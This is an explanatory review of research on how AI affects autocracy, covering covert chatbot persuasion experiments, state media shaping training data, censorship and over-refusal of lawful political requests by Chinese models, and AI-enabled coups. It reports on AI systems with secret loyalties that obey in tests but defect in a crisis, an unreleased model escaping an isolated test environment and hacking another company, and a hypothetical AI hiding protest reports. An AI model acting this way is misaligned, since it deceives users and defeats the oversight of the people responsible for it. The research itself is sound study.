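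*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion on 3,160 people in California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built a chatbot service and let participants get used to it for four weeks. They then gave some participants a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

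Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change could be due to chance, although there was a slight effect on a more sensitive three-question scale.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up in the covert group. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had come across it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the message. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

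Rarity is only part of the explanation. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard one, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The comparison probably favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Many people in the covert group heard the argument days or weeks before the final survey and had time to forget it. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the argument within a day of the survey, the covert effect was about three times the average, although these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

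People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a competitive market, a company that manipulates its users therefore risks losing them. A government that blocks foreign chatbots, as China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, has less reason to worry about losing users and can be less subtle.

To persuade people, a chatbot still has to get them to talk about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. Even a small effect could decide a close election, so covert persuasion may be more useful to the governing party in a hybrid regime than to a ruler who faces no real vote.

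### Competing messages and distrust

Each conversation in these experiments presented only one side of the argument, whereas in a free election several campaigns try to reach the same voters. Suppose two parties have equally persuasive chatbots, and each could win over 5 per cent of undecided voters if the other had none. If both parties use them, much of the effect may cancel out. But if one party is in government and can keep its opponent's chatbot away from voters, it gains the full 5 per cent. Hitler benefited from radio in a similar way once his opponents had lost access to it.

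People may also discount a source they distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. People who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds 28 per cent less than those who read no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

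Labeling a model as foreign, by contrast, made no clear difference to how persuasive it was in an experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told 403 Americans that they were talking to either an American or a Chinese model, though everyone was talking to the same American one. Before the conversation, people trusted the intentions of the supposedly Chinese model less, but it changed their minds about as much.

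The two results are compatible because the warning gave people a reason to think the chatbot was biased against their side, while the label gave people little reason to expect bias on the topics they discussed, social media and government surveillance. Distrust may therefore work best against a government that people have already caught lying. Even so, the warning left almost three-quarters of ChatGPT's effect intact.

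Nazi radio propaganda backfired in some cities, but there was little sign of a general backlash against the chatbots. In the British experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. But all of these experiments took place in democracies. Citizens of an autocracy may have learned to be more suspicious of anything political, or may have fewer ways to check what a chatbot tells them.

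### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it does not own by filling the web with text they learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this, five of them about China.

They first searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for long passages that matched either newspaper articles the government had scripted or articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, up to 24 per cent matched.

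Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who excluded state websites would miss most of this text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data by topic instead, because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects and leaves mostly the official view online.

To test whether state media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answer to whether China was an autocracy was yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China was a democracy.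 Other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the answers these models gave in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese and which in English. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent.

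A similar pattern appeared in a comparison of 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English.

The Llama experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it cannot show how much state media has changed commercial models. Answers in Chinese might be friendlier because censors have removed critical posts from the web, which would be another form of state influence, or because many Chinese writers sincerely support their government. The figure of 75.3 per cent measures how often the Chinese answers were friendlier, not by how much. When Waight and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, every one still gave friendlier answers in Chinese.

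Independent news organisations may be adding to the problem by stopping AI companies from copying their articles. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified 118 million articles in training data from outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. These outlets range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to Russia's RT. In English, the share of these pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The last part of the rise happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the software that collects the data.

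State media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages over the same period, so the share from government-controlled outlets rose only slightly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of the total. State media probably have more influence in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8 per cent of web pages in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, and more than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets.

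Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, which gives governments a faster way to influence them. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When older models read a country's state media before answering, their answers moved towards that country's claims.

It is less clear how often this happens. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated Russian disinformation. They concluded that chatbots mostly relied on the network when few better sources covered a claim. If so, chatbots are most likely to repeat propaganda on obscure subjects, where journalists have not yet rebutted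 it.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to do

Few people inside China depend on American chatbots, and the government regulates Chinese ones directly. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the American models less than 3 per cent. The Chinese model that refused least predated the new rules.

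Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

Asking in English reduced refusals only a little, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain most of the gap. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, as we would expect if companies were following political rules.

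Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined which requests the models refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Some requests asked for help to express an opinion and others for help to organise people. They sent these requests in English to four models from each country:

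| Type of request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns China | 86 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Concerns a foreign democracy | 24 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Concerns a fictional place | 29 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Expresses an opinion | 33 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Organises other people | 60 per cent | 15 per cent |

The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support for it. King and colleagues found a similar focus on collective action among China's human censors.

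The human censors left most criticism online, but the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests to write criticism that targeted a government but did not try to organise people. A company that fears punishment has good reason to refuse too much. Such refusals could deprive the government of complaints it would like to read, although people can still write those complaints themselves.

In 23 per cent of Chinese-language answers, the models avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent of English answers. A count of refusals alone would therefore miss much of the censorship in Chinese.

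Russian chatbots may work in a similar way. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two of them, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. Some refusals in the study occurred only because the model lacked information about the person.

When a censor deletes a post, the author and some readers may notice, and researchers can count the deletions. But only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, so users may not realise how many others have received the same one.

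### Private answers and public crowds

The same privacy makes it doubtful that chatbots help people coordinate. People who see a broadcast or public post also learn that others have received the same information, which they don't learn from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

If a chatbot convinced all 100 people in Granovetter's square that their government was corrupt, some might become angry enough to join a smaller protest than before. But each could still stay home, believing that the other 99 supported the government. If all 100 had read the same accusation on a public page, with hundreds of angry comments beneath it, they would also have learned that others shared their anger.

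Chatbots could still help in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web can tell a user how many people protested yesterday. And if nearly everybody used the same chatbot, people might assume that their neighbours had asked the same questions and received the same answers, which would make the chatbot more like a broadcast.

That assumption is risky because a chatbot can give different people different answers. A government that controlled one could tell likely protesters that nobody else was planning to come. A lie told separately to each person is harder to expose than the same lie on television. The government could also read the conversations, so private chats may reveal more about people's discontent to the state than to their neighbours.

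The persuasion experiments measured people's own opinions and donations, so they cannot settle this question. Researchers could test it by asking participants afterwards how many of their neighbours they think agree with them and how many would join a protest.

AI-written posts on public platforms create a different problem by distorting the evidence people use to judge how many others agree. If 10,000 accounts promise to attend a protest and nobody can tell how many belong to real people, the number is much less reassuring. A ruler can also use fake accounts to invent supporters, and in Edmond's model, rulers benefit when they can easily control many messages. If both sides use fake accounts, the opposition probably loses more, because it often has no better way to show its strength before a protest begins, while a government can send police into the streets.

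### Propagandists and dissidents

So far, governments have used generative AI mainly to produce familiar kinds of propaganda more cheaply. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it closed accounts linked to five campaigns, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. The campaigns used its models to write and translate articles and comments, and none had reached a large audience. OpenAI could report only campaigns it detected on its own service, so more successful ones may have escaped notice.

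*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines one propaganda site with links to Russia, which began using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite articles from other outlets. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI made the propaganda cheaper to produce, but the experiment could not show how many people would have chosen to read it.

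Both state television and independent news organisations in Venezuela have used AI newsreaders. In 2023 state television showed videos in which artificial presenters, posing as journalists from an English-language channel, claimed that reports of the country's economic collapse were exaggerated. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, the government arrested journalists. In response, independent news organisations created two artificial presenters so that no reporter had to appear on camera. President Nicolás Maduro nevertheless began a new term in January 2025.

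The Belarusian opposition presented a chatbot as a candidate in the parliamentary election of February 2024, from which President Alexander Lukashenko's government had excluded every opposition party. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the opposition leader in exile, introduced Yas Gaspadar, a fictional candidate who answered voters' questions with the help of ChatGPT. She pointed out that the police could not arrest him. He was not on the ballot, and Lukashenko's supporters won every seat. The stunt drew attention to the lack of real candidates but gave voters no way to remove the government.

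Kenya's protesters had more success in June 2024 against a government bill that would have raised many taxes. Kelvin Onkundi, a software engineer, released a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT, which explained the long, technical bill in plain language. Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, answered questions about politicians' scandals. On 25 June crowds broke into parliament and police fired on them. The next day President William Ruto refused to sign the bill, although he stayed in office.

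The chatbots may have helped people understand what the bill would cost them, but Kenyans shared the tools and organised the protests on public networks such as X and TikTok. The protests might well have happened without the chatbots, because taxes were already a common grievance and people could read explanations by lawyers and activists. Police can also arrest the people who make such tools, as Kenyan police did in 2025 with Rose Njeri, a software developer whose website helped people send objections to the next finance bill.

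### Who can run the models

Most leading models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through their owners. The owner decides who may use the model and which causes it can be used to argue for. OpenAI used this power to close the propagandists' accounts, and could have used it to close Yas Gaspadar's account too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies that control them could favor one side.

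Downloadable models weaken this control because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy that no company can switch off. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

A delay of a few months is unlikely to matter much for propaganda. Velez and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, a downloadable Chinese model, against Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5 in single conversations about basic income. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Poor autocracies and small opposition groups can therefore obtain a persuasive model. But the government will usually find it easier to get people to listen, because it may control television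 and can block the websites its opponents use.

Some of the most capable downloadable models come from China and may carry Chinese restrictions. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, for help with a lawful petition. It gave a detailed plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. The researchers could not tell whether such restrictions were part of the models themselves or of the online services that provided them. An activist who downloaded a model would be affected only by restrictions within the model.

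Skilled users can also change a downloaded model. The Llama experiment showed that a few thousand articles can shift a model's answers about a government. An opposition group could use the same method to remove a pro-government slant, and a government could use it to add one.

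## AI in place of officials, soldiers and workers

Radio could urge people to kill and cameras could help police identify a protester, but a person still had to do the killing or make the arrest. AI may differ because it can do work as well as carry messages. The outcomes of recent uprisings in Iran and Bangladesh depended partly on whether soldiers chose to keep shooting. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, rulers would depend much less on such choices, and earlier technologies would be a poor guide to AI's political effects.

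### Able or loyal subordinates

Autocrats need generals, police officers and officials, and any of them may steal, lie or plot. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, Steven Feldstein says that from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power through coups by rivals inside the regime. The most capable subordinates are the most dangerous, because a general who can win a war can also seize power. The same trade-off between loyalty and competence led early autocrats to rely on relatives and clients.

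Suppose a ruler needs a general to put down a rebellion. An able general has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding but a 15 per cent chance of staging a coup. A mediocre but loyal one has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and a 2 per cent chance of staging a coup. The ruler's chance of surviving both dangers is 76.5 per cent with the able general (0.90 × 0.85) and 78.4 per cent with the mediocre one (0.80 × 0.98), so the mediocre general is the safer choice. If surveillance cut the able general's chance of staging a coup to 5 per cent, the ruler's chance of survival with him would rise to 85.5 per cent, and he would become the safer choice.

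In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI lets rulers escape this trade-off, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them with machines.

### Watching officials

China tried to monitor officials more closely with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases. A sudden rise in an official's savings, for example, might trigger an alert. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it operated in only 30 counties and cities. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

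Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. But one of its researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, said that the AI could quickly point out a corrupt official but was "not very good at explaining" how it had reached that conclusion. Honest officials would also have reason to fear a system that could not explain its accusations well, and we cannot tell from the figure of 8,721 how many of them it wrongly flagged.

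China still used AI against corrupt officials after the rollback. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes how investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged several public tenders. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the people judging their bids. Officials may accept a system limited to tenders more easily than one that examines their whole lives, because it threatens fewer of them.

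Closer monitoring of officials could also weaken democracies. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or think. AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, so an elected leader with little respect for democratic rules could find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

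But officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, and closer supervision would make this harder. In *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier describe an American agency that uses AI to flag grant applications conflicting with the administration's ideology. They suggest that the real dispute is over the policy, not over whether agencies should follow the president's orders. Nagawa's concern is strongest where the orders are illegal.

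### Replacing officials

Lian points out that even closely watched officials can disobey. Replacing them with AI would remove the problem. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, told an interviewer that many of RT's presenters were artificial. Meduza (2024) quotes her as saying that this was much cheaper than hiring real people, and according to Gunitsky, she added that nobody could arrest the artificial presenters.

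Techdirt (2024) questions Simonyan's claim. Presenters are also unusually easy to replace, because their main task is to read what others have written.

The United Arab Emirates has a much more ambitious plan. In 2026 its prime minister announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cabinet has approved a shared platform on which ministries can build these agents.

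The plan still leaves officials in place. The half of government tasks it covers could include a lot of routine paperwork, and the government is training more than 80,000 employees to use the agents. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes the official line, "Human leads, AI enables".

However, a system can have rules for human control that its users mostly do not follow. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in six countries, including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. They found features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ sharply between kinds of regime. One such feature was users' failure to follow the rules for human oversight. Six cases cannot show how common this is,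 and the comparison did not measure whether the systems made any government more secure.

A ruler who wants to replace officials with AI also has to survive the transition, when the officials know they will be replaced and can still plot, but AI cannot yet do their jobs. An article in Fortune (2026) describes a similar danger in economic reform, which can empower a new business class and drive the old elite towards a coup. The owners of AI companies could become such a class. A rich Gulf monarchy might be able to compensate the officials it replaces, but a poor military regime probably could not.

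### Depending on engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier mainly object that a ruler who automates the state comes to depend on the few engineers who run the machines. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. The engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler, who lacks the expertise to check their work. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, President Putin relied on the security services to report what was happening. In a future revolt, engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the warnings by a few hours.

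They cite Russia's treatment of its technology workers after the invasion of Ukraine. The government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. These benefits show that skilled workers were hard to replace, but not that the government feared betrayal, since banks and arms factories needed them too.

Rulers can reduce the risk of sabotage by splitting engineers into teams and comparing their results. Suppose 20 engineers run a surveillance system, any one of them can sabotage it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning against the ruler in a given year. The chance that at least one turns is about 18 per cent. If two teams of ten run separate systems and the ruler compares the results, sabotage stays hidden only if each team has a traitor. The chance of that is about 0.9 per cent. Autocrats have long had rival security services watch each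 other in the same way. The calculation assumes that engineers turn independently, but a plotter might recruit from both teams.

Most autocracies would also depend on foreign companies for AI. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' AI plans, and Microsoft, IBM and Google Cloud are among the partners in the country's government platform. The American government has already shown that it can cut off access. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

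Gunitsky points out that foreign guards are also an old protection against coups. The Byzantine emperors employed Scandinavian warriors, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. A foreign AI supplier can paralyse a government by cutting off service, but has little hope of ruling the country. A ruler can avoid a cut-off by downloading a model, but would still need chips to run it and people to maintain it.

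### Would more autonomous AI help?

Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, although Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who expected it to become fully autonomous soon. If AI could repair and retrain itself, the people who maintain it would lose much of their power.

The ruler would still have to trust whoever built the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A developer might train a system to obey the ruler in every test but side with somebody else in a crisis. If that system trained its successors, it might pass the loyalty on even after the developer had left.

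The ruler would also have to trust the AI. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company. Schneier and a co-author treat this as a case of AI completing a task in a way its controllers did not intend. If a ruler told such a system to keep the number of reported protests low, it might, like a frightened governor, suppress the reports rather than prevent the protests.

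Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will escape control by authoritarian states as easily as control by democracies. The argument is a philosophical one about the limits of law and does not show that any state has lost control in this way.

If AI became more autonomous, a ruler would therefore depend less on the engineers who maintain the system and more on the people who built it and on how it behaves. The ruler might still accept this, because even an imperfectly loyal AI could be a smaller risk than an ambitious general.

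### Machines that confirm mistakes

AI also depends on the information that an autocracy collects, which brings back the ruler's information problem. In their essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can make this problem worse and undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost).

For example, suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police distrust one of them and send it 80 of their 100 officers. They will make about four times as many arrests there as in the other. A model trained on arrests will rate that district as four times as dangerous and recommend sending most of the officers there again. Each round of arrests seems to confirm the original prejudice, and the leaders may trust that prejudice more because it now comes from a computer.

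Officials can also corrupt the data on purpose. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a case from Henan province in 2022. After a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks, local officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have seen signs of infection among depositors instead of anger about the banks. Officials may also exaggerate threats when the centre demands vigilance.

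Democracies make such mistakes too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose them, and voters can remove a government that refuses to listen. An autocrat also has some outside checks. A lost battle or an empty shop shows that a report was false even if no one dares to say so, and a careful ruler can send officers to randomly chosen districts to test the model. Farrell and colleagues' argument therefore applies best to facts that stay hidden for a long time, such as how many people would support a revolt.

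The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. Yang found that censorship AI was less accurate when there was already more repression, because people who hide their views leave less useful information in the data. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people begin to reveal what they really think.

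Collecting more data may not help a government identify its opponents if fear changes what they say. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people oppose the government, and 60 per cent of them use a certain phrase online, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Flagging everyone who uses it would find 180 opponents and 70 others, so 72 per cent of those flagged would be opponents. If fear reduces opponents' use of the phrase to 12 per cent, the same rule would find 36 opponents and 70 others. Only 34 per cent of those flagged would then be opponents, barely more than the 30 per cent expected from choosing people at random. More posts would measure the difference between 12 and 10 per cent more precisely without widening it.

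Yang also found that data from freer countries could improve the censorship AI. An autocracy can therefore benefit from foreigners' honesty, but their posts will not show which of its own citizens are pretending.

### Behaviour that is hard to fake

Yang's finding concerns what people write, but months of payments, journeys and phone calls are harder to fake. Gunitsky gives the example of software that detects a change in an official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants with their own interests. Satellites can also show whether a factory is operating, whatever the governor reports.

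This reply is strong when the ruler wants to know a physical fact or trace stolen money, as the Chinese corruption cases show. It is weaker for judging loyalty, because software has few known cases of disloyalty to learn from, and better data on behaviour does not add more cases.

Phone and travel records may look the same for an official who visits a sick friend every week and one who visits a fellow plotter. An officer who would desert only in a crisis, like a protester who would join only a large crowd, may have no plan to discover. Autocrats are therefore likely to learn much more from AI about their officials' money and movements than about what those officials would do in a crisis.

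### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Rulers have needed ordinary people's work as well as their obedience. In early states, people could sometimes bargain over taxes because rulers needed help collecting them. If AI replaced most workers, rulers might have less reason to bargain.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories of why modern elites extended the vote. Economic growth often made countries more equal, so the rich had less reason to fear that poor voters would tax them heavily. Governments also needed mass armies and offered political rights in return for service, which helps explain why Europe's universal suffrage laws mostly came around major wars. And industrialists needed educated workers, whose skills gave them bargaining power.

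AI could weaken all of these incentives by concentrating wealth and replacing soldiers and skilled workers. Von Knebel concludes that labour automation and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger.

The effect on bargaining power is clearest in taxes. If a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from workers, a strike that halves their payments costs it 40 dollars. If it gets 90 dollars from a few highly automated companies and 10 from workers, the same strike costs it 5. Many oil states are already in a similar position.

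However, von Knebel may dismiss the fear of revolt too quickly. The review expresses doubt that this fear drove democratisation, partly because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. But unarmed people can also threaten a government, as East Germans did in 1989. The review also concentrates on transitions that leaders began or assisted, leaving out many of the cases where revolt mattered most. If fear of crowds is an important reason rulers share power, unemployed citizens will keep some leverage until the government has machines that can stop them.

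Mass armies do not bring democracy on their own. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men without giving them free elections. Their service may have given them bargaining power, but they still needed unions, parties or other organisations to use it.

Boix gives a more conditional account. In the first industrial revolution, factories relied on unskilled workers, wages were low, inequality was high, and only well-off men, if anyone, could vote. Twentieth-century mass production needed more skilled workers, whose rising wages helped establish democracy. In the postwar period, 75 per cent of countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9 per cent in the poorest two-fifths.

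Boix distinguishes two possible futures. Under "quasi-automation", AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, and the political effect depends on how many people can acquire those skills. Under "full automation", nobody's labour is necessary, and the main conflict is between those who own capital and those who do not. In 2021, Boix considered quasi-automation more likely, but language models can now write software and prove new theorems, so advanced skills look like less reliable protection against being replaced.

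Poorer countries face an extra danger in both futures. Many have developed by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, but a factory without workers can cost no more to run in Europe or the United States, near its customers. Losing foreign factories would slow the growth that has helped other countries sustain democracy.

In rich democracies, Boix expects elections to limit the damage, because parties that want to win must respond to people who have lost their jobs. In support of this view, politicians compete for the votes of pensioners, who neither work nor serve in the army. Norway also stayed democratic after it discovered oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state has a large income that does not come from wages. But most Norwegians still work, and pensioners live among voters who do, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's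 labour were needed.

Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that anger about AI could lead voters to elect leaders who would use AI to dominate everyone else. Boix's argument holds only if elections remain fair after such a leader wins.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a faster way for a democracy to end. If AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use it to seize power with very few human accomplices.

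They identify three things that would make this easier. Institutions might build an AI workforce that is loyal only to the person in charge. Somebody might build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI and use it before anyone else could respond.

The need for human cooperation protects democracies today. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, protesters gathered outside, and lawmakers voted within hours to lift the decree. Armed robots under Yoon's personal control might have carried out his orders.

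The same machines could protect an autocrat already in office, since generals could no longer order their troops to overthrow the ruler. AI might therefore make coups less likely in autocracies and more likely in democracies. That would be its clearest advantage for autocracies. But if the machines were secretly built to obey their developer, the developer could overthrow an autocrat as suddenly as an elected president.

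No coup of this kind has happened, and the scenario depends on several things going wrong together. Language models can plan and hack, but they would need robots or people to occupy a parliament. Rivals may soon have similar AI, since the best downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones. However, a few months could be enough for a coup, and the leading companies also have models they have not released.

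Governments could also make such a coup harder by acting before the machines exist. Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules that forbid AI from helping anyone seize power illegally, auditing it for secret loyalties, and giving more than one institution access to the most capable systems. An autocrat has little reason to accept a machine that can refuse orders, but an elected government has more, because its opponents may control the same machine after the next election.
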